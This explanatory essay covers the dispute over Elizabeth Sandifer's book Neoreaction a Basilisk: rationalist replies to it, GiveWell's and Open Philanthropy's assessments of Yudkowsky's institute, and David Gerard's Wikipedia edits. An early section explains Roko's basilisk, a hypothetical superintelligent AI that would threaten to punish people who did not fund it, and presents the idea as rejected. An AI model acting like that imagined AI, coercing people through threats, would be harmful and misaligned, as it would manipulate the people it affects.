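# Rationalist Responses to Elizabeth Sandifer and the "Sneer" Critique

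## What Sandifer argued and whom she was writing about

*Neoreaction a Basilisk* is a book by the critic Elizabeth Sandifer about the online far right. Its long title essay compares Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, who oppose democracy, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects their politics and writes mainly about the danger that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Sandifer released the essay to Kickstarter backers in 2016 and a longer collection to the public in 2017. Yudkowsky's admirers objected to her grouping him with Yarvin and Land. The dispute has since spread to Wikipedia and to a forum that exists to mock those admirers, and has grown to include whether mockery is a fair way to criticise anybody.

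Sandifer is a former humanities academic, and she acknowledged in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2016) that computer science was well outside her field. Many of her readers knew her from *TARDIS Eruditorum*, a blog where she covered every televised *Doctor Who* story in order and used them to tell a history of British culture since 1963. She also writes about comics and William Blake. In a review on the book's Goodreads page, Kit Power describes the inevitable Blake section as a running joke among her readers. Sandifer explained on her site, Eruditorum Press, that she based the book's title on Blake's *Europe a Prophecy*, which has a giant snake on its title page.

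### The people and their movements

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. The people who gathered there, and later around Scott Alexander's blogs, call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. They overlap with effective altruism, a movement to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its standard example of money well spent is mosquito nets that protect against malaria. This explains a joke in Sandifer's publicity about a future AI that will torture you forever for buying a net instead of spending the money on AI.

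Alexander wrote *Slate Star Codex* and then *Astral Codex Ten*. He has written both a sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought and one of the most widely linked rebuttals of it, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. He has continued to criticise Yarvin, arguing in *Moldbug Sold Out* that the early Yarvin expected populist dictatorship to end in disaster and that the later Yarvin hopes readers will not notice the missing safeguards. Sandifer's essay on Alexander's prose, "The Beigeness", came later and started a separate argument.

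Yarvin is a software engineer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement, grew from his blog and took its programme from him. VoegelinView, a journal of political philosophy, summarises that programme as total privatisation of the state, with democracy replaced by a network of city states under authoritarian "CEO monarchs". Land, who developed the movement's theory, had taught at the University of Warwick, where he belonged to a group of 1990s cyberpunk theorists, before he resigned and moved to China. His essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave neoreaction its other name. The essay starts with libertarians who had despaired of democracy, including the investor Peter Thiel.

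David Gerard was a leading editor of RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that is critical of the rationalists and not run by them. Sandifer credits him as the main author of its article on Roko's basilisk. Gerard (2016) wrote in a post announcing the Kickstarter that he had helped research and edit her book.

### Roko's basilisk

The basilisk in the title is a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in July 2010. It depends on a little decision theory, which the community's wiki explains in *Roko's basilisk*.

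In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the wiki's version, both get $10 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the most popular account among specialists, judges a choice only by what it causes. It recommends defecting, since defecting pays more whatever the other player does. If the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so cooperating pays ten times as much as defecting, but causal decision theory still recommends defecting. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory to deal with such cases. An agent following it treats its choice as the output of a computation that copies or accurate models of the agent are also running. Two such agents can cooperate without any contact if they know enough about each other, even when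 one lives long before the other.

Roko noticed that threats might work the same way as promises. The wiki explains this with two agents, Alice and Bob, where Bob exists some time after Alice. Bob will treat Alice well if she left him a large sum of money and badly if she did not. If Alice can read Bob's source code before he exists, she already knows this, and the threat seems to work on her even then.

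Roko replaced Bob with a superintelligent AI pursuing the goal Yudkowsky had sketched for such a machine, which was roughly what humanity would want if it could think its values through. Roko argued that this AI would want to exist as early as possible, and might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction and did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. People who had thought about the argument were the most likely targets, because they had the best chance of modelling the AI well enough for its threat to affect them. By this reasoning, just reading the post would put you in danger, hence the name "basilisk".

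Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, complained that most later retellings reverse this and present the post as a demand for donations. Gerard commented in the original thread that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

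Most of the LessWrong users who answered Roko rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people for their past choices uses up resources and changes nothing. An agent clever enough to receive such a threat can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, so that nobody gains by threatening it. Yudkowsky later added that no human has the detailed knowledge of a future AI that the scheme requires.

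His first response was much less calm. He called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject. In his comment, he said he wanted to spare people nightmares, which Roko had mentioned somebody at the institute was having. He also wanted to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people who thought about them in enough detail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to qualify. He later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right but had worried that some unknown variant might work. Since reading about it could do nobody any good, he thought posting it was a rotten thing to do to people. He also called his outburst foolish.

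The two accounts are fairly consistent, but not entirely. In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote as if blackmail from the future were a danger to anyone who thought hard enough about it, so people who had only that comment to go on understandably concluded that he was frightened. But the comment isn't evidence that he believed in Roko's particular AI. In it he also advised ignoring all such threats, which makes them pointless.

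The ban lasted several years and made the basilisk famous. LessWrong users could not explain on their own site what they thought, so RationalWiki became the main source. An early passage there, written by an anonymous editor, asserted that the rationalists "really do believe" in the dangerous idea. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* joked about the basilisk and *Slate* ran a long article on it. Bensinger pointed out that RationalWiki said people used the basilisk argument to drum up support and money but gave no example of anyone doing so, and that other outlets then repeated the claim. This is circular sourcing, in which several sources appear to agree but derive from one another. Bensinger nonetheless put much of the blame on LessWrong's moderators, as did other members. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky had no right to complain about RationalWiki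 after censoring the alternative.

Sandifer knew the basilisk story was overblown. In May 2016 she wrote that Yudkowsky does not believe in the basilisk and that it never frightened large numbers of people. Her publicity was less careful, and the blurb reproduced on the book site Bookrastinating describes him as a crank who once "freaked out" over a threat from a future computer program.

### The book and its editions

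Sandifer posted excerpts through the spring of 2016 and opened the Kickstarter around the first of May. It raised $3,000 in eighteen hours, according to Gerard, and had passed $13,000 with a day to go, when she wrote *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read For a While*. It had drawn more backers than any of her earlier campaigns. Backers could read the title essay as a PDF in May and could buy exclusive print editions, including a "conspiracy zine". Sandifer was still writing the further essays, which served as stretch goals, so the people who attacked or defended the book that spring were arguing about the title essay and in some cases only about excerpts.

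The 2017 general edition, subtitled *Essays on and Around the Alt-Right*, is 354 pages long, and Open Library's record credits Jack Graham alongside Sandifer. In her launch post, *Neoreaction a Basilisk: Book Launch* (2017), Sandifer counts seven essays. The first is the title piece, the second is about Gamergate, the 2014 online campaign against women in video games, and the third is an essay on Donald Trump that one reader compared to a Lovecraft story. The fourth, which she wrote with Graham, is a Marxist attack on the Austrian School of free-market economists. The last three are about the conspiracy theory that lizard people run the world, feminists who oppose trans rights, and Peter Thiel. Academics have since taken some notice of the book, and NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge hosted a talk on it in October 2022.

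### The title essay

The premise of the title essay is "Let us assume that we are fucked." Sandifer assumes that catastrophe is coming and that ordinary liberal politics will not prevent it, and examines how three people with ambitious systems of thought followed those systems to monstrous conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to make reasoning rigorous and AI safe, but the idea of a torturing god appears on his own website. Yarvin tries to engineer a new politics and, according to the publisher's summary, ends up wanting the Stuart kings back.

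In *Neoreaction a Basilisk: Excerpt One* (2016), Sandifer argues that Karl Marx haunts Yarvin. She calls Yarvin a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, because he asks Marx's questions and starts from similar observations but fizzles out a few steps later. In more than a million words on his blog, she found 113 mentions of Marx, none of them part of any extended engagement, compared with 469 of Hitler. Yarvin once devoted an essay to the claim that America is a communist country and went through ways to interpret it without naming Marx. An article in the journal boundary 2 online later credited Sandifer with noticing that Yarvin cannot take Marxism seriously.

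Sandifer also examines Land's use of the first person. Yarvin writes "I" constantly, while Land uses the first person only once in *The Dark Enlightenment*, which lets him summarise Yarvin at length without ever quite endorsing him. She concludes that Land values Yarvin as a symptom. In Yarvin's work, the true nature of liberalism finally becomes explicit, and individual liberty is reduced to the right to leave. Beyond that lies Gnon, Land's name for reality, whatever reality turns out to be.

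The essay then digresses deliberately. Sandifer discusses Thomas Ligotti, a horror writer who sees consciousness as a cruel accident, alongside Milton's *Paradise Lost*. *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, an early preview, treats horror as a way of doing philosophy, in which a thinker flees one unbearable conclusion by repeatedly saying "no" until another stops him. She complains that the neoreactionaries always choose the most dramatic "no" available, which is usually the least interesting. A long section on Blake's visionary poems comes later, and at least one sympathetic Goodreads reviewer said he lost track of her argument there. Readers who followed it report that she reaches a gentler conclusion. owlectomy (2016), a backer who reviewed the book that July, took her to be arguing that rationality needs empathy and imagination to get beyond a narrow view of the world.

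### A passage at work

Sandifer thought *Neoreaction a Basilisk: Excerpt Five* (2016) might be her favourite because it joins so many subjects. She begins with Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique whose *Black Skin, White Masks* describes a split in the colonised person, who has one self among other black people and performs another for whites. Fanon called this misery. Sandifer asks whether better circumstances might produce a version of this split worth having, and says Yudkowsky is the best example so far.

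She gets there through Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people perfectly offers you two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. But people who take both find the opaque box empty. Timeless decision theory treats the choice and the prediction as two runs of the same computation, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Sandifer is interested in what it would be like to live this way. You would be both the person deciding and an outsider forecasting the decision, in what she calls a "self-imposed panopticon". This is the doubleness Fanon described, but without the colonial setting. She says a believer is in the same position before Milton's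 God, and she ends with Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper on machine intelligence describes a machine trying to pass for human before a judge.

Sandifer's reading doesn't establish whether timeless decision theory is correct. To refute the theory, she would have to find a false premise or a case where it gives bad advice, and she doesn't try. She dismisses the perfect predictor as silly, although LessWrong's wiki argues that the same difficulty arises without one wherever people's choices are correlated. A literary critic instead looks for patterns, echoes of other books and what a writer avoids, and succeeds if readers see the text differently afterwards. Her comparison with Fanon could therefore be a good one even if Yudkowsky's mathematics were flawless.

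Sandifer is offering a reading, but she still makes factual claims. She writes that Yudkowsky's whole reason for the theory is to be in constant communion with the AI that he hopes will keep him alive as a simulation. This is a claim about a living man's motives, and she quotes nothing from him to support it, though she quotes Fanon and W.E.B. Du Bois in the same passage. According to the wiki, his interest came from the problem of controlling advanced AI, because without a sound theory of decisions, people might build machines that behave erratically. In the same excerpt, Sandifer calls European culture unique in never having been taken over by another. Commenters under the post cited the Moors, the Mongols and the Ottomans as counterexamples.

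In May 2016, Sandifer said she had not meant the book as a comprehensive refutation, though it summarises the arguments against all three men and adds some new ones. On Goodreads, one backer called it a "lengthy refutation", while another thought it closer to a roller coaster than to an organised argument. A third, writing in 2018, thought some of the readings were meant more to ridicule their subjects than to explain them.

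## Replies to the book in 2016: the charges of smear and misreading

During her Kickstarter, Sandifer sent out review copies of the title essay and offered one to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to trash it. Most of the early responses came from rationalists, several of them on Tumblr. She collected them in an Eruditorum Press roundup, *Basilisk a Reaction*, with a few lines on each. Because she was trying to attract backers, her summaries are better evidence of who replied, and in what mood, than of their exact objections.

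### The first reactions

Yudkowsky's reply was the shortest. According to Sandifer, he told everyone to stop talking about the book, calling it only "[CENSORED]". She joked that he was at least consistent in how he reacts to basilisks, and that she was sure it would work just as well this time. But he may have thought the book misrepresented him and not wanted to advertise it. Sandifer reported elsewhere that he had complained about being linked to neoreaction when news of the book first got around. "[CENSORED]" may even have been a joke at his own expense, since many outsiders knew him mainly for banning discussion of the basilisk, but Sandifer's account is too brief to settle how he meant it.

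The Tumblr user and fiction writer nostalgebraist reviewed the book in a long series of posts. Sandifer called the posts a mixed review and a thoroughly good read, and argued that such a long and nuanced response was enough to make the case for the book. She also admitted that she had strengthened a few passages in the draft because of it, though she doesn't say which. She evidently thought some of the criticism was right.

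Another Tumblr user, psybersecurity, wrote three posts. Sandifer called the main one a "good bad review", meaning that the reviewer had made a serious effort to understand the book and had sensible reasons for disliking it. A second post, "Pwning Sandifer", tried to deconstruct her in turn by reading her text against itself. She graded it as middling, which she thought was very good for a first attempt. She particularly enjoyed psybersecurity's horrified declaration that Thomas Ligotti was pure evil.

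A response by socialjusticemunchkin imitated the book's style over roughly ten parts and deliberately left out the ninth, as a joke about Yarvin never writing part 9c of his *A Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations*. Sandifer thought it reasonably clever. She was also calling the rationalists a cult that month, but they answered her at length, and some of them were clearly having fun.

### Two different complaints

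The most hostile response came from the blogger nydwracu, who was active among both rationalists and neoreactionaries. In a reply on Eruditorum Press in early May, Sandifer said he was the main person spreading the claim that she was trying to slander Yudkowsky and the rationalists by tying them to neoreaction, supposedly as part of a communist propaganda campaign. She said she had sent him a preview copy so that he could at least trash it honestly, and called him a white nationalist.

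A commenter on her post, evidently him, replied "lol" to that label and promised to email her a list of disagreements about Yarvin once he had finished the book. He added that none of this would matter much to the book's effect on "the false Yudkowsky-NRx narrative" (NRx is short for neoreaction), and that the effect would be the same if the book contained only pictures of Teletubbies.

The Teletubbies line helps separate two complaints that people often treated as one. The first is that the title and the grouping of the three men make Yudkowsky look like part of the far right by association, whatever the text says about him. The second is that Sandifer gets his ideas wrong. Answering one complaint may not answer the other, because even an accurate account of his ideas can smear him if it sits between two chapters on fascists, and any misreading would still be wrong in a book about him alone.

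The commenter nydwracu was inconsistent in objecting to guilt by association, since in the same comment he asked how many degrees of separation there are between Yale and Hitler, and between Harvard and the Khmer Rouge. Another commenter looked forward to seeing him defend Yarvin while objecting to arguments built on "a mere constellation of associations". But Yudkowsky also objected to guilt by association, and the objection's merit doesn't depend on who raises it.

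There is also some evidence that the grouping affected readers. Kit Power, a friendly reviewer, says in the StoryGraph version of his review that he knew none of the source material. He introduces Land, Yarvin and Yudkowsky as the writers Sandifer identifies as the key intellectuals behind alt-right philosophy, then adds in brackets that Yudkowsky is "emphatically not" an alt-right thinker, but that his work heavily influenced the other two. Power had clearly taken in the disclaimer, but he also came away with a belief about Yudkowsky's influence on the far right that he admitted he had no means of checking. owlectomy, another backer, thought the book was organised around the rationalist, neoreactionary and alt-right movements and how they intersect.

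Sandifer's publicity also associated Yudkowsky with the alt-right. Her 2017 launch post for the longer collection promised readers a book about the alt-right that makes fun of "right-wing assholes. And Eliezer Yudkowsky." The full stop separates him from the right-wing targets, but the post still names him immediately after them.

### Sandifer's answer

In her May reply, Sandifer answered the complaint about association by writing, "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary." She said he explicitly repudiates the philosophy and has shown nothing but hostility to its worst beliefs. Even RationalWiki, which is critical of him, makes much the same point in its article *Neoreactionary movement*. Sandifer apologised in case she had ever suggested otherwise and offered to edit the passage if she could. She also called him a nice bloke and said she didn't want to cause him distress.

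She then denied that she was equating the people in the book. Borrowing an analogy from a defender on Tumblr, she pointed out that the essay also includes Frantz Fanon and the socialist novelist China Miéville. She said that putting Yudkowsky in a book with neoreactionaries no more makes him a neoreactionary than including Miéville and Fanon makes Yarvin a socialist or Nick Land black.

The analogy is weak. Sandifer uses Fanon and Miéville to help her think about her subjects, but Yudkowsky is one of the three subjects, and half the title comes from an episode on his website. She seems to have known this, because she went on to say that she was "obviously" insinuating something by joining the two words in the title, and that it was fair to ask what.

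Her explanation was that the rationalists "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily", and she listed people, websites and a funder that the two groups had in common. If this is true, there is nothing unfair about a book on the subject. Linking two movements is only guilt by association when the connection is flimsy, or when a writer uses it in place of an argument against somebody's ideas. Her reply fully answers the crude charge that she called Yudkowsky a neoreactionary, but the subtler charge of guilt by association depends on how large the overlap was.

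She also had to explain why she had included Yudkowsky, who was by her own account the odd man out. She said he is a crackpot and she likes crackpots. Her evidence included his lack of significant accomplishments in AI, his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, and his habit of calling people "deathists" if they decline to be frozen after death for possible revival. She called him "basically the leader of a totally amazeballs cult". But she also said that she had needed somebody in the book who wasn't evil, and that Yudkowsky was one of the good guys, "like that Ned Stark fellow", the honourable lord who is beheaded in *Game of Thrones*.

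This is affectionate in its way, but it doesn't answer the complaint about misreading. Sandifer promised that the book would serve as a great introduction to why all three men are wrong, but in her reply she describes what sort of person Yudkowsky is and never explains what is wrong with any particular argument of his. A crackpot can be right, so even an accurate portrait of him wouldn't refute his ideas.

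### What the charity evaluator wrote

Sandifer's portrait of Yudkowsky as a crackpot includes an easily checked claim that a major charity watchdog had evaluated his institute and declared that donating to it "would likely cause active harm to their stated mission".

The watchdog is GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. The evaluation is a long LessWrong post by Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, about the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was called until 2013. Karnofsky did write that withholding money from the institute was "likely better for its mission than donating to it", so Sandifer didn't invent the claim.

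Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's case. The institute planned to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals that humans would approve of, and then to build such an AI or help others do so. He asked readers to imagine that it had succeeded, and that a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its proof that the AI was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the AI on, arguing that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

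His second objection was that the institute ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it shows you the best route and leaves you to decide, whereas an agent would also drive you there. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps by default, and worried that the institute was steering people towards agents. Companies have since built agents, which weakens this part of his argument. Finally, he thought the institute was relying on a very specific story about the future, and that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals was more than 90% likely to prove confused, irrelevant or unimportant.

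Karnofsky criticised the organisation just as severely, saying it had few impressive endorsements and no good way of telling whether it was succeeding. He also pointed to the theft of $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people, and he suspected that this led them to blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning.

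All of that helps Sandifer. But her one-line version leaves out several things that change the picture:

- GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky asked readers to attribute the specific arguments to him alone.
- He thought the institute's work was far more likely to have no effect than to increase the risk of human extinction.
- Part of his case for withholding money was that it would give the institute a reason to improve. This is a different thing from saying that each dollar does damage.
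- He thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, and he greatly enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing.

The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the evaluation and replied that most of the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered clearly. LessWrong's users made the post the most upvoted article in the site's history, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. One would expect a cult to be more hostile to a man who advises people to stop funding its leader. Sandifer cited the evaluation in the same paragraph in which she called the rationalists a cult, but its reception is evidence against that charge, though it doesn't refute everything people mean by the word.

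Her timing was also unlucky. In September 2016, four months after her reply, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was one of the people who made the decision.

Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations" about the institute's research. It had asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to help review work the institute had picked as particularly good. One paper impressed its reviewer, but overall the advisers compared the output to what a bright graduate student might manage in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the institute's main line of research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered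 giving about $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it.

It gave the smaller sum partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly to recognise the institute's early work on the value alignment problem, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue what its makers want. The institute had written about this in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. That work is an accomplishment of some kind, though not the kind Sandifer meant when she said Yudkowsky had none in AI.

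Open Philanthropy came close to agreeing with Sandifer about harm in one respect. It believed the institute's undiplomatic talk about AI risk had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with the institute.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a further $3.75 million over three years, after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of the institute's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought there was a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It added $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, with its view of the pros and cons largely unchanged. MIRI (2020) called the 2020 grant its largest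 to date. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

In May 2016, Sandifer was repeating a judgement that Karnofsky had actually made four years earlier, but she left out its qualifications, and he was about to stop acting on it. Karnofsky and his colleagues had described an insular and overconfident group with an unproven research programme and an important early insight. One could call the group's founder a crackpot on that basis, but Karnofsky didn't, and he later helped fund the group.

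### The charge in 2022

Six years later Sandifer was much harsher. In *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022), an interview with the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs*, she said that Yudkowsky has no computer science qualifications, has never built an AI, cannot code as far as she knows, and doesn't understand how AI works on a technical level. She quoted his line that an AI need neither love nor hate you to use your atoms for something else, and agreed that it was chilling. But she called his work "purely science fiction" as an account of technology, and said he passes it off as scholarship. She also called him "a kind of weirdo cult leader".

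Some of what she said contradicts her earlier account. In 2016 she had written that the basilisk didn't freak out a huge number of people, but now she said that the "AI cultists, broadly speaking", had all had an epic meltdown over it. She also described Yudkowsky screaming in capital letters that talking about the evil AI would bring it into existence, though his actual worry in 2010 was blackmail.

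She told the interviewer that the rationalists functionally believe they are infallible, at least collectively. This is hard to reconcile with their enthusiasm for Karnofsky's post, in which he told them they had no good evidence for believing in their own superior rationality.

Sandifer also dropped the disclaimer in the interview. After discussing Yarvin, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, several Republican politicians, Scott Alexander and Yudkowsky, she said that all the people she had been describing were very stupid, and shortly afterwards that "these people are very, very evil". She may have been thinking only of those with political power, and the magazine condensed the conversation before publishing it. But she made no exception for Yudkowsky, whom she had once put in her book because he wasn't evil. Anyone who learned about him from this interview wouldn't know that she regarded him as an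 opponent of neoreaction.

Even Sandifer's admirers caught a mistake in her claim that Yarvin found his first readership on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky got his start. In the thread *Elizabeth Sandifer on the neoreactionaries* on r/SneerClub, a forum devoted to mocking the rationalists, one commenter posted links showing that Yarvin had already started his own blog in April 2007 and was known on several others. The earliest trace of him the commenter could find at Overcoming Bias was from that July.

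Describing the danger itself as "purely science fiction" has become harder to defend, because by late 2026 some of the best-known researchers in AI took it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed the institute's papers, have both warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. Their warnings don't vindicate Yudkowsky's particular arguments, because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The advisers had also doubted that the institute's theories would be much use for AI built with deep learning.

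### A reader who stayed away

Neither the 2016 reply nor the 2022 interview addresses the complaint that Sandifer misreads Yudkowsky's ideas. mesh_cos, a reader who shared Sandifer's interest in *Doctor Who*, mysticism and continental philosophy, took that complaint seriously and avoided the book as a college student. All the discussion mesh_cos had seen suggested that the book was a "deliberate misreading" of rationalist culture, meant to equate it with bigotry and far-right fantasies of apocalypse. To mesh_cos, the book felt like a glimpse of a future self who had become a jerk.

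Several years later, mesh_cos read the book after all and wrote on StoryGraph that it "wasn't so bad". It seemed to mesh_cos a serviceable overview of Land and Yarvin, though mesh_cos acknowledged not having read either of them. It also seemed a rather pointless critique of Yudkowsky, first of all because someone other than Yudkowsky had invented the basilisk.

The review also makes the specific charges that Sandifer's summaries of her 2016 critics omit. The most serious concerns the ban on discussing the basilisk. mesh_cos compares Roko to someone who speculates that an incantation would set off a nuclear explosion and then posts it online for people to try. Posting it was foolish for anyone who took the idea as seriously as Roko did, and you could say so without believing that the incantation worked. According to mesh_cos, Sandifer quotes Yudkowsky's angry comment but leaves out the parts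 where he makes this point. The comparison fits Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, and if Sandifer did cut those parts, she removed the reason for his anger.

A weaker charge concerns Yudkowsky's writing on quantum physics, which Sandifer brings up as the mark of a dilettante and then drops. mesh_cos replies that Yudkowsky was only popularising the majority view among quantum physicists. But he was defending the many-worlds interpretation, which has serious supporters but has not generally come out ahead in polls of physicists. It is still fair to complain that Sandifer dismisses his physics without finding an error in it.

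The reviewer mesh_cos was most bothered that Sandifer writes appreciatively about the prose and thought of Land, whom the review identifies as the inventor of "hyper-racism", but has much less patience with Yudkowsky, who seemed to mesh_cos not nearly as awful. The reviewer thought Sandifer had judged them by which one sounded more academic, since Land writes like an avant-garde theorist and Yudkowsky writes educational fan fiction.

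## David Gerard, Wikipedia and the evidence for a link with neoreaction

For several years, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had a section about neoreaction. Sandifer's book helped her friend David Gerard find a citation for it, but she didn't write the section, since Wikipedia had banned her in 2013. In 2024, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains accused Gerard, in *Reliable Sources*, of using his friends' publications to get his own opinions into Wikipedia.

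The accusation involves one of Wikipedia's basic rules, a ban on original research. Editors must cite a published source for any claim they add, and they argue over which publications count as reliable. Gerard, an administrator of the site since 2004, is prominent in those arguments. TracingWoodgrains thinks he favours outlets he agrees with. On RationalWiki, for instance, Gerard wrote of the Huffington Post that "the truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he defended it as a perfectly normal news organisation.

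TracingWoodgrains calls himself a close onlooker with strong opinions, counts many rationalists as friends, and introduces Gerard as one of their longest-standing "malicious critics". He decided to write after Gerard boasted of giving background to the *Guardian* for a harsh article about a conference TracingWoodgrains had attended. He interviewed dozens of people and searched three decades of archives. Gerard declined to comment, replying, "I can't see this as any sort of productive use of my time, sorry."

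### Gerard's years on LessWrong

Gerard joined LessWrong in October 2010 and posted more than 3,000 comments. He was mostly friendly at first, but by early 2014 he found much of the site repellent. TracingWoodgrains describes this as a failed romance. He thinks Gerard was disappointed with what had happened to the internet as a whole, and that LessWrong became his "go-to scapegoat".

The LessWrong user mike_hawke objected to the "psychologizing" in the comments and suggested the real causes might lie in parts of Gerard's life that the archives don't record. TracingWoodgrains replied that the passage began with "My impression is" and that he had kept his opinions separate from his facts. mike_hawke still found it took effort to tell them apart while reading. Another commenter, who had dealt with Gerard on Tumblr, had hoped the article would explain him but was as mystified as before.

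In his own defence, TracingWoodgrains said that few people would read an hour-long account of Wikipedia edits unless somebody made a story of it. He is probably right, but that doesn't make his explanation of Gerard's motives more likely to be true. Readers can check the edits in Wikipedia's public history, but not the motives behind them.

The user cata was more bothered by the article's popularity, and disliked seeing LessWrong enjoy a story in which "we good guys are being wronged by the bad outsider". Another user, gwern, answered that Gerard wasn't an outsider and had made himself a big part of the site's history. A third commenter pointed out that Gerard had posted about fifty times as many comments there as TracingWoodgrains. These replies rebut the claim that Gerard was an outsider, but not cata's other complaint, that the community likes to read about its own mistreatment. Gerard's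 long membership also makes him more credible in one way, because he had read the site closely for years and knew who posted there, though he may have borne a grudge.

### His work with Sandifer

Gerard and Sandifer edited Wikipedia together from the early 2000s and worked out much of an essay on how to write sensible rules for it. In the essay, Gerard warned that people could use the guideline on reliable sources as a bludgeon. According to TracingWoodgrains, he once proposed rewriting Wikipedia's page on the subject the way he and Sandifer preferred, and mentioned that she had taught a course on it.

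Gerard and Sandifer were also both involved in a Wikipedia dispute over the article on Chelsea Manning, the military leaker. Gerard locked the article in August 2013 after a fight over whether to use her new name. Sandifer attacked Wikipedia's handling of the dispute in several articles, and in one she gave details of an opposing editor's real-life identity. That editor had earlier given interviews under his real name, but was by then trying to keep his editing separate from his work. Wikipedia's arbitration committee admonished Gerard and banned Sandifer indefinitely.

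Gerard and Sandifer were open about their collaboration. When Gerard advertised her Kickstarter in May 2016, he said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer thanks him in the acknowledgments for pointing her towards the sources she needed. She also cites RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, which he edited hundreds of times.

TracingWoodgrains goes much further and calls the title essay "Gerard's masterwork". He describes it as leftist free association on Gerard's obsessions, and adds that this is "not a guess". But the acknowledgments show only that Gerard helped Sandifer find material. He did that for six months and edited the result, which gave him a good deal of influence over what she knew, especially about a community she never belonged to. It doesn't follow that he thought of comparing timeless decision theory with Fanon,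 or that he suggested bringing in Blake, whom her readers had come to expect in anything she wrote.

TracingWoodgrains doesn't seem to know the rest of the book very well either. He counts six essays instead of the seven listed in Sandifer's launch post because he leaves out the one about lizard people. He also says that all but the title essay "were forgotten the day they were written".

### From RationalWiki to Wikipedia

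Gerard began editing RationalWiki's basilisk article in early 2013 and its article on neoreaction in early 2014. One of his first edits to the neoreaction article brought in LessWrong by mentioning that Michael Anissimov, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, had become a neoreactionary. Wikipedia articles could not cite any of this because RationalWiki was too weak a source.

Wikipedia's LessWrong article had mentioned neoreaction for years, in a sentence saying that the site had come up in articles about online monarchists. One of these, from the technology news site TechCrunch, reported that neoreactionaries occasionally appeared on forums such as Hacker News and LessWrong. In 2016, shortly after publicising the Kickstarter, Gerard stopped another editor from removing the reference. The editor then tried to add context by listing subjects that LessWrong's users discussed more often,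 and Gerard demanded reliable sources for those. He maintained that the wider world knew LessWrong for only two things, one of which was neoreaction. When somebody else objected that neoreaction wasn't popular on the site, Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2% of members called themselves neoreactionaries.

Then Adam Riggio published an essay about Sandifer's book, and Gerard added it to the citations. According to TracingWoodgrains, over the next few years Gerard questioned the survey's reliability several times, gave neoreaction its own section and deleted the survey. He also replaced a citation for Yudkowsky's hatred of reactionaries with Riggio's essay, quoting Riggio in a footnote as saying that Yudkowsky had many reactionary fans despite finding their racist politics disgusting.

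If Riggio learned this from Sandifer, and she from Gerard, then Gerard was in effect citing himself, but TracingWoodgrains doesn't show where Riggio learned it. He writes that Gerard and Sandifer "got another friend" to review the book, but gives no evidence that either of them asked for the essay, and later describes Riggio as only a friend of a friend of Gerard's. Sandifer could also have checked Gerard's leads herself. If he sent her to a neoreactionary's blog and she read it, her account depended on the blog and not just on his word.

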